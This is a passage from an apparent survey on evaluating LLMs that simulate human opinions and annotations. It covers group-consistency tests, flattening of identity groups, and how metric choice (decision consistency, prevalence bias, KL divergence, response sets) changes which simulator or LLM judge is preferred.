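One test can find errors on groups without human labels. In *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (AAAI, 2026) had models rate how harmful claims are to specific groups on a six-point scale, answering as a man, as a woman and as an average person. If men average 2 and women average 4, the population of men and women can't average 5, so a model that gives those three ratings must have at least one of them wrong.

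For each claim, one can work out the share of men, q, that the simulated average implies:

average = q × men + (1 − q) × women

The weak test requires q to lie between 0 and 1 on a chosen proportion of the claims about a topic. The strong test requires one value of q to fit all of them, as it would if the average person always stood for the same population. Suppose men average 2, women average 4 and the average person 2.5 on one claim, so q, the weight on men, is 0.75. If the three ratings on another claim are 3, 4 and 3.75, q is 0.25. Both values lie between 0 and 1, as the weak test requires, but the pair fails the strong test because no single mixture of men and women can produce both averages.

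Neumann and colleagues tested six models on four divisive topics, using four ways of asking for an average opinion, for a total of 96 combinations. Only 12 passed the weak test when at least 80% of claims had to comply, and two passed at 90%. The strong test sets a stricter condition, but 19 combinations passed it because a model fails only if the data rule out every value of q. That is less likely when answers are noisy or nearly identical for men and women. Amazon's Titan model passed on two topics with every value of q from 0 to 1 still possible.

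The weak test has the opposite problem. If the simulated ratings are 4.0 for men, 4.1 for women and 4.2 for the average person, the simulator fails even though the average person's rating is only 0.1 points outside the range between men and women. A model that makes men and women too similar will often fail for this reason, so the failure rate doesn't show how large the inconsistencies are. A simulator that swaps men's and women's ratings can pass both tests, because neither test uses human labels.

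Neumann and colleagues therefore also compared the simulated gender gaps (women's average rating minus men's) with those in about 1,600 human annotations of 160 claims. The table gives the gap error for three models.

| Topic | GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023) | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +1.65 | −1.34 | −1.89 |
| Black Americans | +1.72 | −1.01 | −0.92 |
| Entertainment | +1.59 | +0.39 | +0.47 |
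| Obviously true or false claims | +0.43 | +0.10 | +0.10 |

On abortion, the human gap was about 1.8 points. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo produced a gap of 3.4, nearly twice as large, while GPT-5-mini produced none. The other newer models also understated the gaps on divisive topics. The human gap on any single claim is very uncertain because each claim has only about ten annotations and only 31% of the annotators are women, but averaging over a topic reduces the noise.

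Fine-tuning a later version of GPT-3.5 Turbo on 40 of the claims brought its gender gaps into line with the human ones on all ten topics. The model still passed the strong consistency test on only one topic in four, so a simulator can evidently reproduce the difference between two groups without reproducing how they combine into a population.

### Flattened and misportrayed groups

A simulator can get a group's average right and still make its members too alike. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) calls this flattening. It uses "misportrayal" for answers that are closer to what outsiders imagine a group would say than to what its members say. The researchers collected answers from 3,200 people, some answering as themselves and others imitating a group they don't belong to. They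 compared these with answers from four 2023 models imitating 16 identity groups. Most answers were free text, which they compared by wording and by meaning.

Misportrayal was most consistent for non-binary people and people with impaired vision. When GPT-4 was asked about immigration in the role of a person with impaired vision, it focused on not being able to see crowds at the border. When models were asked what life is like for the group in America, their answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers in 18 of 24 combinations of model and measure for people with impaired vision, and in 16 of 24 for non-binary people. The effect did not appear on annotation tasks such as judging toxicity, because neither the personas nor people's own identities changed the answers much.

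Flattening appeared in every model and on every question, including the annotation tasks. Across 100 answers sorted into five categories, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three. The comparison is slightly unfair because people categorised their own answers while GPT-3.5 categorised the models', but measures based on the text itself also showed flattening. Raising GPT-4's temperature made its answers incoherent before they became as varied in meaning as people's.

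Wang and colleagues attribute flattening to training that rewards the most likely text, and they expect it to persist in newer models trained the same way. That explanation is incomplete, because cross-entropy, the usual training objective, is lowest when a model reproduces the true spread of answers, so it doesn't by itself favour the most common one. Later training that makes models overconfident is a more likely cause, and so is the method used to get answers from the model. *Necessary for What?* points out that drawing one answer per simulated respondent can turn an attitude that is common in a group into a near-unanimous one.

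### Do demographics predict individual annotators?

Persona prompting relies on facts such as age and gender to predict how someone will label a text. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on more than 70,000 answers by Americans to the World Values Survey. Detailed personas did not clearly improve the two open models overall and often made them worse. They also shifted errors from some subgroups to others.

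The models in that study may not have learned how demographics relate to answers. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) therefore tested whether a model can learn the connection. They combined five datasets on intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment, with 147,648 labels from 2,614 annotators. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict each annotator's label from the text alone, from the text plus the annotator's age, gender, race and education, or from the text plus the annotator's ID number.

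For new texts labelled by annotators the model had seen in training, demographics improved the predictions a little, and the annotator's identification number improved them much more. Adding demographics to the identification number had no effect. For annotators the model had not seen, demographics hardly helped.

The model improved because it used demographics to identify individual annotators. If only one annotator in a dataset is a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description identifies her. The improvement came mostly from annotators with unique profiles, and there was no consistent improvement for those who shared a common profile. Researchers who test a model only on annotators from its training data could easily mistake this for knowledge about groups.

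However, demographics can matter for groups even when they barely help predict individuals' labels. Suppose 35% of one group and 25% of an equally large group flag a comment. Knowing someone's group then explains only 1.2% of the variance in individual labels, but a simulator that predicts the overall rate of 30% for both groups is off by five points on each and misses the ten-point gap between them. Orlikowski and colleagues cite earlier work in which annotator characteristics explained less than 10% of the variance in several datasets. Their result is therefore evidence against simulating particular people from demographics, and they allow that predictions of group distributions may turn out differently.

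### Estimating a group's view better than its members do

Models may be quite good at predicting a group's overall view. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) asked people and models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find each of 120 online comments toxic. The correct answer was the percentage of a separate set of annotators from that group who had called the comment toxic. For each comment, this set included about 55 women, about 55 men and 15 non-binary people.

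A single estimate from a GPT model had a lower squared error than a single estimate from a human, even when the human belonged to the group being judged. People tended to underestimate how many group members would object, and their estimates varied a lot. Women's estimates of men's judgements were especially poor.

For women's judgements, a single model estimate was also about as accurate as the average of labels from three to five women. However, so few yes-or-no labels give only a rough estimate of a percentage. If 70% of women find a comment toxic, the average of k labels has an expected squared error of 0.7 × 0.3/k. With four labels this is 0.053, the same squared error as a model estimate that is off by 23 percentage points. With 50 labels, the typical error falls to about six points. The models' advantage therefore applies to projects that can afford only a few annotators from each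 group.

Accurate estimates for each group also don't guarantee accurate estimates of the gaps between groups. Amin and colleagues correlated the estimated and true gaps across comments. For the gap between women and men, the correlation was 0.27 for people estimating their own group's view and 0.34 for the best model, not a significant difference. For the gap between men and non-binary people, it was 0.31 for people but below 0.08 for several models, including DeepSeek-R1 32B and GPT-5.1 at high reasoning effort. GPT-5.1 did about as well as people when it reasoned less.

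The models' written reasoning suggests why more reasoning can make their predictions worse. Qwen3 32B estimated that 42% of non-binary people would find a comment containing "MEN ARE TRASH" toxic, on the grounds that the comment did not target them, but the true figure was 89%. The model had applied a definition of toxicity instead of predicting how people would react.

All 16 models tested on the DICES safety ratings made larger errors as the group narrowed from college graduates to female graduates to Black and Latina graduates. Small samples of human raters may explain part of this increase, since each conversation had only slightly more than 100 raters and few of them can have belonged to the narrowest group. But for several models, the error fell as the group narrowed from Generation Z to young men to young men without a college education. Group size therefore doesn't reliably predict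 how well a model will estimate a group's view.

Estimating a group's average is easier than reproducing its internal disagreement. For a single yes-or-no item the two tasks are the same, because the share who say yes determines the whole distribution. But on a four-point scale, a polarised group can have the same average as one whose members all choose the middle labels.

Estimating a group's answers and simulating its members also call for opposite behaviour when a question is repeated. If 70% of a group would say yes, a good estimator answers "70%" every time, whereas ten simulated members should give about seven yeses and three noes. Amin and colleagues found that further training of Gemma 3 12B cut the variance of its repeated estimates from about 0.033 to 0.001, while its average bias grew from 0.009 to 0.098. The lower variance makes a single estimate more dependable, but in a model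 that simulates individual annotators, the same consistency would make members of a group agree far more than real people do.

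## How the choice of metric changes which simulator is preferred

Whether an error is harmless or serious can depend on how the simulated labels will be used, so choosing between simulators has to start with that use.

### Three simulators and one threshold

Suppose a platform hides a comment if at least half of its annotators would call it toxic. Three simulators estimate the share of annotators who would call each of four comments toxic.

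| | Comment 1 | Comment 2 | Comment 3 | Comment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 10% | 45% | 55% | 90% |
| Simulator F | 10% | 55% | 45% | 90% |
| Simulator G | 30% | 25% | 75% | 70% |
| Simulator H | 20% | 60% | 65% | 90% |

Simulator F is closest to the humans on average, but it wrongly hides Comment 2 and wrongly leaves Comment 3 up. Simulator G is off by 20 percentage points on every comment but still gets every decision right, because each of its estimates falls on the same side of 50% as the human figure.

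*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) uses two measures of this kind. It is the published version of the work on forced choices described in the first section. Decision consistency is the share of items on which the human and simulated labels lead to the same decision. Prevalence bias is the simulated share of items at or above the threshold minus the human share. The last column below gives the correlation between human and simulated variances.

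| | Average total variation distance | Decision consistency | Prevalence bias | Correlation of variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator F | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Simulator G | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0 | −1.00 |
| Simulator H | 0.09 | 0.75 | +0.25 | 0.91 |

F's prevalence bias is zero because its two wrong decisions cancel out. F would suit someone who only wants to know how many comments are toxic, but not a moderator. H makes fewer wrong decisions than F but overstates the number of toxic comments. Guerdan and colleagues prove that any two measures can rank some pair of models in opposite orders, unless one measure is an order-preserving rescaling of the other.

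The average distance is a good metric when the platform has not yet chosen a threshold. If the human share is p and the simulated share is q, the two decisions differ only when the threshold lies between p and q. If every threshold from 0 to 1 is equally likely, they differ with probability |p − q|, which is the total variation distance for a question with two labels. Averaged over all thresholds, F therefore gives the correct decision 95% of the time and G 80% of the time. At a threshold of 50%, F is correct only half the time.

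Decisions near the threshold are also unreliable when people make them. If 45% of a population finds a comment toxic, a majority of a five-person panel will label it "toxic" 41% of the time, and two such panels will reach the same decision only 52% of the time. Decision consistency therefore needs a human baseline, just as distance metrics do.

### Deriving the metric from the use

"How common are harmful outputs?" can refer to the share of outputs that most people would call harmful or to the average share of people who object to an output. Prevalence bias measures a simulator's error on the first, and the average signed error measures its error on the second. H overstates the first by 25 percentage points and the second by about 9.

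Training a reward model has different requirements, because the size of the majority matters. A reward model scores a chatbot's possible answers, and developers train it on people's choices between pairs of answers. In the usual version, if a share q of people prefers the first answer, the model learns to score that answer ln(q/(1 − q)) higher than the second. For a pair on which 90% of people agree, the difference should be 2.2. If the simulator predicts 70%, the difference is only 0.85, and the reward model treats a clear preference as a weak one. If the simulator predicts 100%, the difference has no upper limit.

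If the reward model fits the simulated shares exactly, its extra cross-entropy on human choices equals the Kullback-Leibler divergence with the human distribution first, so that divergence is a natural metric for this use. If the four comments were four pairs of answers, G, the best simulator for filtering at 50%, would be the worst here, with an average divergence of 0.15 bits, about ten times F's 0.014. G also has the pattern of disagreement backwards, since it is most divided on the two items that people find clearest.

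Researchers studying a single group need that group's signed error, and they also need the gap error if they compare the group with another. Researchers studying how the same people's answers to several questions relate need a joint measure, because the simulator with better marginals can have worse correlations, as happened in a comparison of fine-tuning and persona prompts on the World Values Survey.

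### Letting raters mark every reasonable label

All these measures use the human shares as the reference, although forcing raters to choose one label can distort those shares. Guerdan and colleagues compare forced choices with response sets, where raters mark every label that could reasonably apply. They treat the response sets as the correct target, so a comment counts as toxic if enough raters include "toxic" in their response sets.

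Whether this changes a decision depends on β, the probability that someone who picked "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic". Suppose 40% pick "toxic" when they have to choose, and β is 0.3. Then 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 58% find "toxic" reasonable. At a threshold of 50%, the platform leaves the comment up if it counts forced choices and hides it if it counts response sets. The forced choices alone don't determine β, because infinitely many combinations of response sets would produce the same choices.

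An example in the paper's appendix shows how the choice of metric can reverse a ranking. The example is about judges, models that rate other models' outputs in place of human raters. The table applies the example's numbers to a toxicity question.

| | Only "toxic" reasonable | Only "not toxic" reasonable | Either reasonable | Pick "toxic" if forced | Accept "toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 40% | 50% | 10% | 40% | 50% |
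| First judge | 0% | 60% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Second judge | 40% | 50% | 10% | 50% | 50% |

The second judge has the same views as the humans. But when either label is reasonable, the humans pick "not toxic" and both judges pick "toxic". The first judge therefore matches the humans' forced choices perfectly, with a Kullback-Leibler divergence of zero, while the second has a divergence of 0.03 bits. Comparing the shares of answers that accept each label puts the second judge first, with a squared error of zero. The paper reports a squared error of 0.01 for the first judge, which gives the same ranking, but its own numbers imply 0.17, because all of that judge's answers accept "not toxic", compared with 60% of the humans'.

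Guerdan and colleagues tested how often this matters on 11 rating tasks, covering toxicity, natural language inference, and the quality of summaries and chatbot replies. Nine commercial models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek Chat, served as judges, and each rated every item ten times in both formats. For each measure of agreement with humans, the researchers selected the judge with the best score, then checked how far it fell short of the best available judge on decision consistency and prevalence bias.

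The measures fell into three types:

- **Majority labels.** Hit rate is the share of items on which the judge's most common label matches the human majority. Cohen's kappa and similar statistics correct such agreement for chance.
- **Forced-choice distributions.** These measures include Kullback-Leibler divergence, cross-entropy, Jensen-Shannon divergence and squared error.
- **Response sets.** The main measure is the squared error between the shares of humans and of judge ratings that accept each label.

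The usual validation with forced choices selected judges that performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets. Measures based on majority labels chose poorly even when β was small. Among the forced-choice measures, Kullback-Leibler divergence with the humans first did best, and it stayed close to the response-set measure until the human β reached about 0.2 to 0.3. (A caption in the appendix names the opposite direction as the better one, but the main text and its examples consistently favour putting the humans first.)

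The judges resolved ambiguous items very differently. On the fluency of summaries, β ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 across models. On the same task, GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked best by Kullback-Leibler divergence with the judge's distribution as the first argument, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest prevalence bias. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo would have added 0.28 to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries. This happened even under the assumption that every human found only one label reasonable, because the judges still differed from the humans in how they chose.

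The 31% depends on assumptions about the human raters, because the datasets contain no human response sets. Guerdan and colleagues assumed a value of β for the humans on each task and varied it over the range they had estimated for the judges. They also used the response sets to define the correct decisions and averaged the results over many thresholds, which favours a distance calculated from the same response sets. A platform that acts on forced votes has a different target, so a forced-choice measure may suit it better. The experiment shows that the question format can change which judge is preferred, but it does not show how often this happens with real raters.

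In a separate test with 50 artificial judges, all the metrics led to about equally good choices of judge when humans and judges resolved ambiguity in the same direction, or when every item had only one reasonable label. The most direct remedy is therefore to remove the ambiguity, for example by adding a clearly defined "maybe" or "tie" option. In the artificial data, one rating per item on an unambiguous task led to as good a choice of judge as three ratings per item on an ambiguous one.

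If that isn't possible, Guerdan and colleagues recommend collecting response sets. For existing data, researchers can collect ratings in both formats for a small subset and use them to estimate β. In their experiments, one or two hundred paired ratings worked almost as well as knowing β exactly. This method assumes that β is the same for every item in a task, which is unlikely if some comments are much more ambiguous than others.

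### Asking lawyers which prediction is better

Guerdan and colleagues judge a metric by the decisions it leads to, while Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2025), in *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, judge it by whether it ranks models as experts do. Kurniawan and colleagues also propose new metrics adapted from satellite image analysis, where one patch of ground can be part land and part water.

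Their soft accuracy sums the smaller of the human and predicted shares for each label, Σ min(p, q), and averages the result over items. Because the shares add up to one, this equals one minus the total variation distance, so both metrics rank simulators the same way. Simulator A scores 0.9 on the comment about voting, which means that 90% of its predicted label distribution overlaps with the human one.

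The soft micro F1 score extends this to questions on which annotators can mark several labels:

F = 2 Σ min(p, q) / Σ (p + q)

Here the sums run over all labels and items, and the shares no longer have to add up to one, so the score is suitable for response sets. In the example with two judges, the humans accept "toxic" in 50% of cases and "not toxic" in 60%, while the first judge accepts "toxic" in 40% and "not toxic" in 100%. The first judge's score is 2 × (0.4 + 0.6)/(1.1 + 1.4) = 0.8, and the second judge's is 1.

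Kurniawan and colleagues prove that soft accuracy is never higher than one minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence in bits. If humans split 50/50 and a model predicts 20/80, soft accuracy is 0.70, but the Jensen-Shannon score is 0.93. They consider 0.93 misleading because it is a near-maximum score for a clearly wrong prediction. The two scores still tend to rank predictions similarly, correlating at 0.92 to 0.98 on randomly generated human and model distributions. In the same test, entropy correlation was almost unrelated to either score.

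The comparison with experts used about 11,000 descriptions of legal problems, written by people seeking free legal help in Australia. An average of 5.5 practising lawyers had marked which of 33 areas of law applied to each problem. The researchers trained two language models, RoBERTa and Llama 3 8B, with 13 different methods. They then showed lawyers a problem and the predictions of two methods, and asked which was more accurate. The lawyers could also choose both or neither. Before seeing the predictions, they had to select the relevant areas of law, so that the models wouldn't influence their expectations.

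Kurniawan and colleagues ranked the training methods using about 1,200 judgements from 18 lawyers. They considered a metric good if its ranking of the methods correlated with the lawyers' ranking. The Jensen-Shannon score and soft micro F1 were among the best. The researchers recommend reporting both, and focusing on the soft metrics when the result must be easy to interpret.

This is useful evidence about one purpose, describing a single legal problem accurately. Because the lawyers judged one problem at a time, they couldn't see whether a method had identified which problems divide lawyers. Entropy correlation therefore had little chance to do well, and the test does not show that it is worse for finding contested items. Each pair of methods was also compared on only three or four texts per model, so small differences between metrics mean little.

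The same study suggests that a developer doesn't have to train on a metric to do well on it. Across six datasets, training on the individual labels or on the label shares was at least as good as training directly on the metric in 23 of 26 comparisons.

### When the usual score cannot separate the models

Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse*, had a practical reason to look for other metrics, since readers often disagree about whether a tweet contains an enthymeme, an argument that leaves a premise or conclusion unstated. For example, one tweet argues that the covid vaccine doesn't work because vaccines take more than a day to create, leaving readers to supply the claim that somebody created it in a day.

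The data consist of 1,482 tweets about vaccination and immigration, each with votes from five annotators. Pastor and Oostdijk first scored their models with macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms for each label and averages the results. Every fine-tuned model levelled off at about 0.67, regardless of the amount of data, the added features or the type of training label. Always answering "no enthymeme" would score about 0.40, so the models had learned something, but their scores were so similar that there was little reason to prefer one over another.

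They therefore grouped metrics by what each one measures about the votes. They also built a model, betabin, that predicts how many of the five annotators will vote yes. When an ordinary model trained on vote shares outputs 50%, this can mean either that readers are likely to be divided or that they are likely to agree, but on an answer the model cannot predict. Betabin can distinguish these cases because it gives a separate probability to each possible count from zero to five. Its macro-F1 matched that of a model trained on the text alone, and it did better on every measure of the shape of the vote distribution. Betabin is therefore clearly preferable for someone who wants to know how divided readers will be, but has no advantage for someone who needs only a verdict.

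Pastor and Oostdijk also added a metric for single votes, which tests whether a model's errors fall on votes that are unusual for the annotator who cast them. If an annotator almost always sees an enthymeme, missing their one "no" is less worrying than missing their usual "yes", but an error rate counts both the same.

The choice of test items can distort the comparison too. With five annotators and two labels, the closest possible vote is three to two. On items with that vote, a model that always predicts 50% is off by 10 percentage points, while a model that predicts the majority label with certainty is off by 40. On unanimous items, the model that always predicts 50% is off by 50 points and the other model makes no error. A test limited to contested items therefore rewards a model for predicting close to 50% every time, even if it can't tell contested items from clear ones. This may explain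 part of the advantage that ordinary models had over reasoning-trained ones on Ni and colleagues' contested items.

### The case for a single headline number

One could reply that a benchmark needs a single number, because simulators can't be compared if every developer reports a different metric. A long list of metrics also lets developers emphasise whichever one favours their own simulator, much like trying many prompts and reporting only the best result.

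The choice of metric can decide which simulator wins. When Rizzi and colleagues rescored a competition, replacing cross-entropy changed most teams' ranks. This is a good argument for choosing the main metric before the test, but not for using the same metric everywhere. A headline metric implies a particular use, even if nobody states it. For example, reporting the average distance for yes/no questions means assuming that every decision threshold is equally likely.

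The choice of metrics still matters when several are combined into one score. Simulator G beats F by 0.90 to 0.73 on the average of soft accuracy and decision consistency, but F beats G by 0.82 to 0.60 when the average also includes the correlation of variances, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Kurniawan and colleagues used a combined score, the geometric mean of several metrics, to choose training settings without favouring any one metric. That is reasonable for a study of metrics, but a platform that filters comments has no reason to accept worse decisions in exchange for a better entropy correlation.

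A benchmark that serves several uses can keep one headline number for ranking and also publish the predictions for each item, so that others can calculate the metric they need. A moderator choosing between F and G would pick the wrong one if given only the average distances of 0.05 and 0.20.

The table matches common uses to metrics. A second human panel should be the same size as the first.

| Use | Metric | Baseline | Failure it cannot detect |
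|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating how many outputs are harmful | Prevalence bias | Second human panel | Wrong decisions that cancel out |
| Filtering at a fixed threshold | Decision consistency at that threshold | Second human panel; the same decision for every item | Wrong shares on the right side of the threshold |
| Filtering at a threshold not yet chosen | Average total variation distance | Second human panel; the average human share for every item | Errors that cluster around the threshold chosen later |
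| Training a reward model on disagreement | Kullback-Leibler divergence, humans first, with entropy correlation | Smoothed majority labels | Forced choices that hide what raters find reasonable |
| Studying one group | Signed error, and gap error for comparisons | Second sample of the group; the same prediction for all groups | Members who agree with each other too much |
| Estimating how many people object to several items | Joint distance | Independent draws from the human shares | The wrong individuals objecting |
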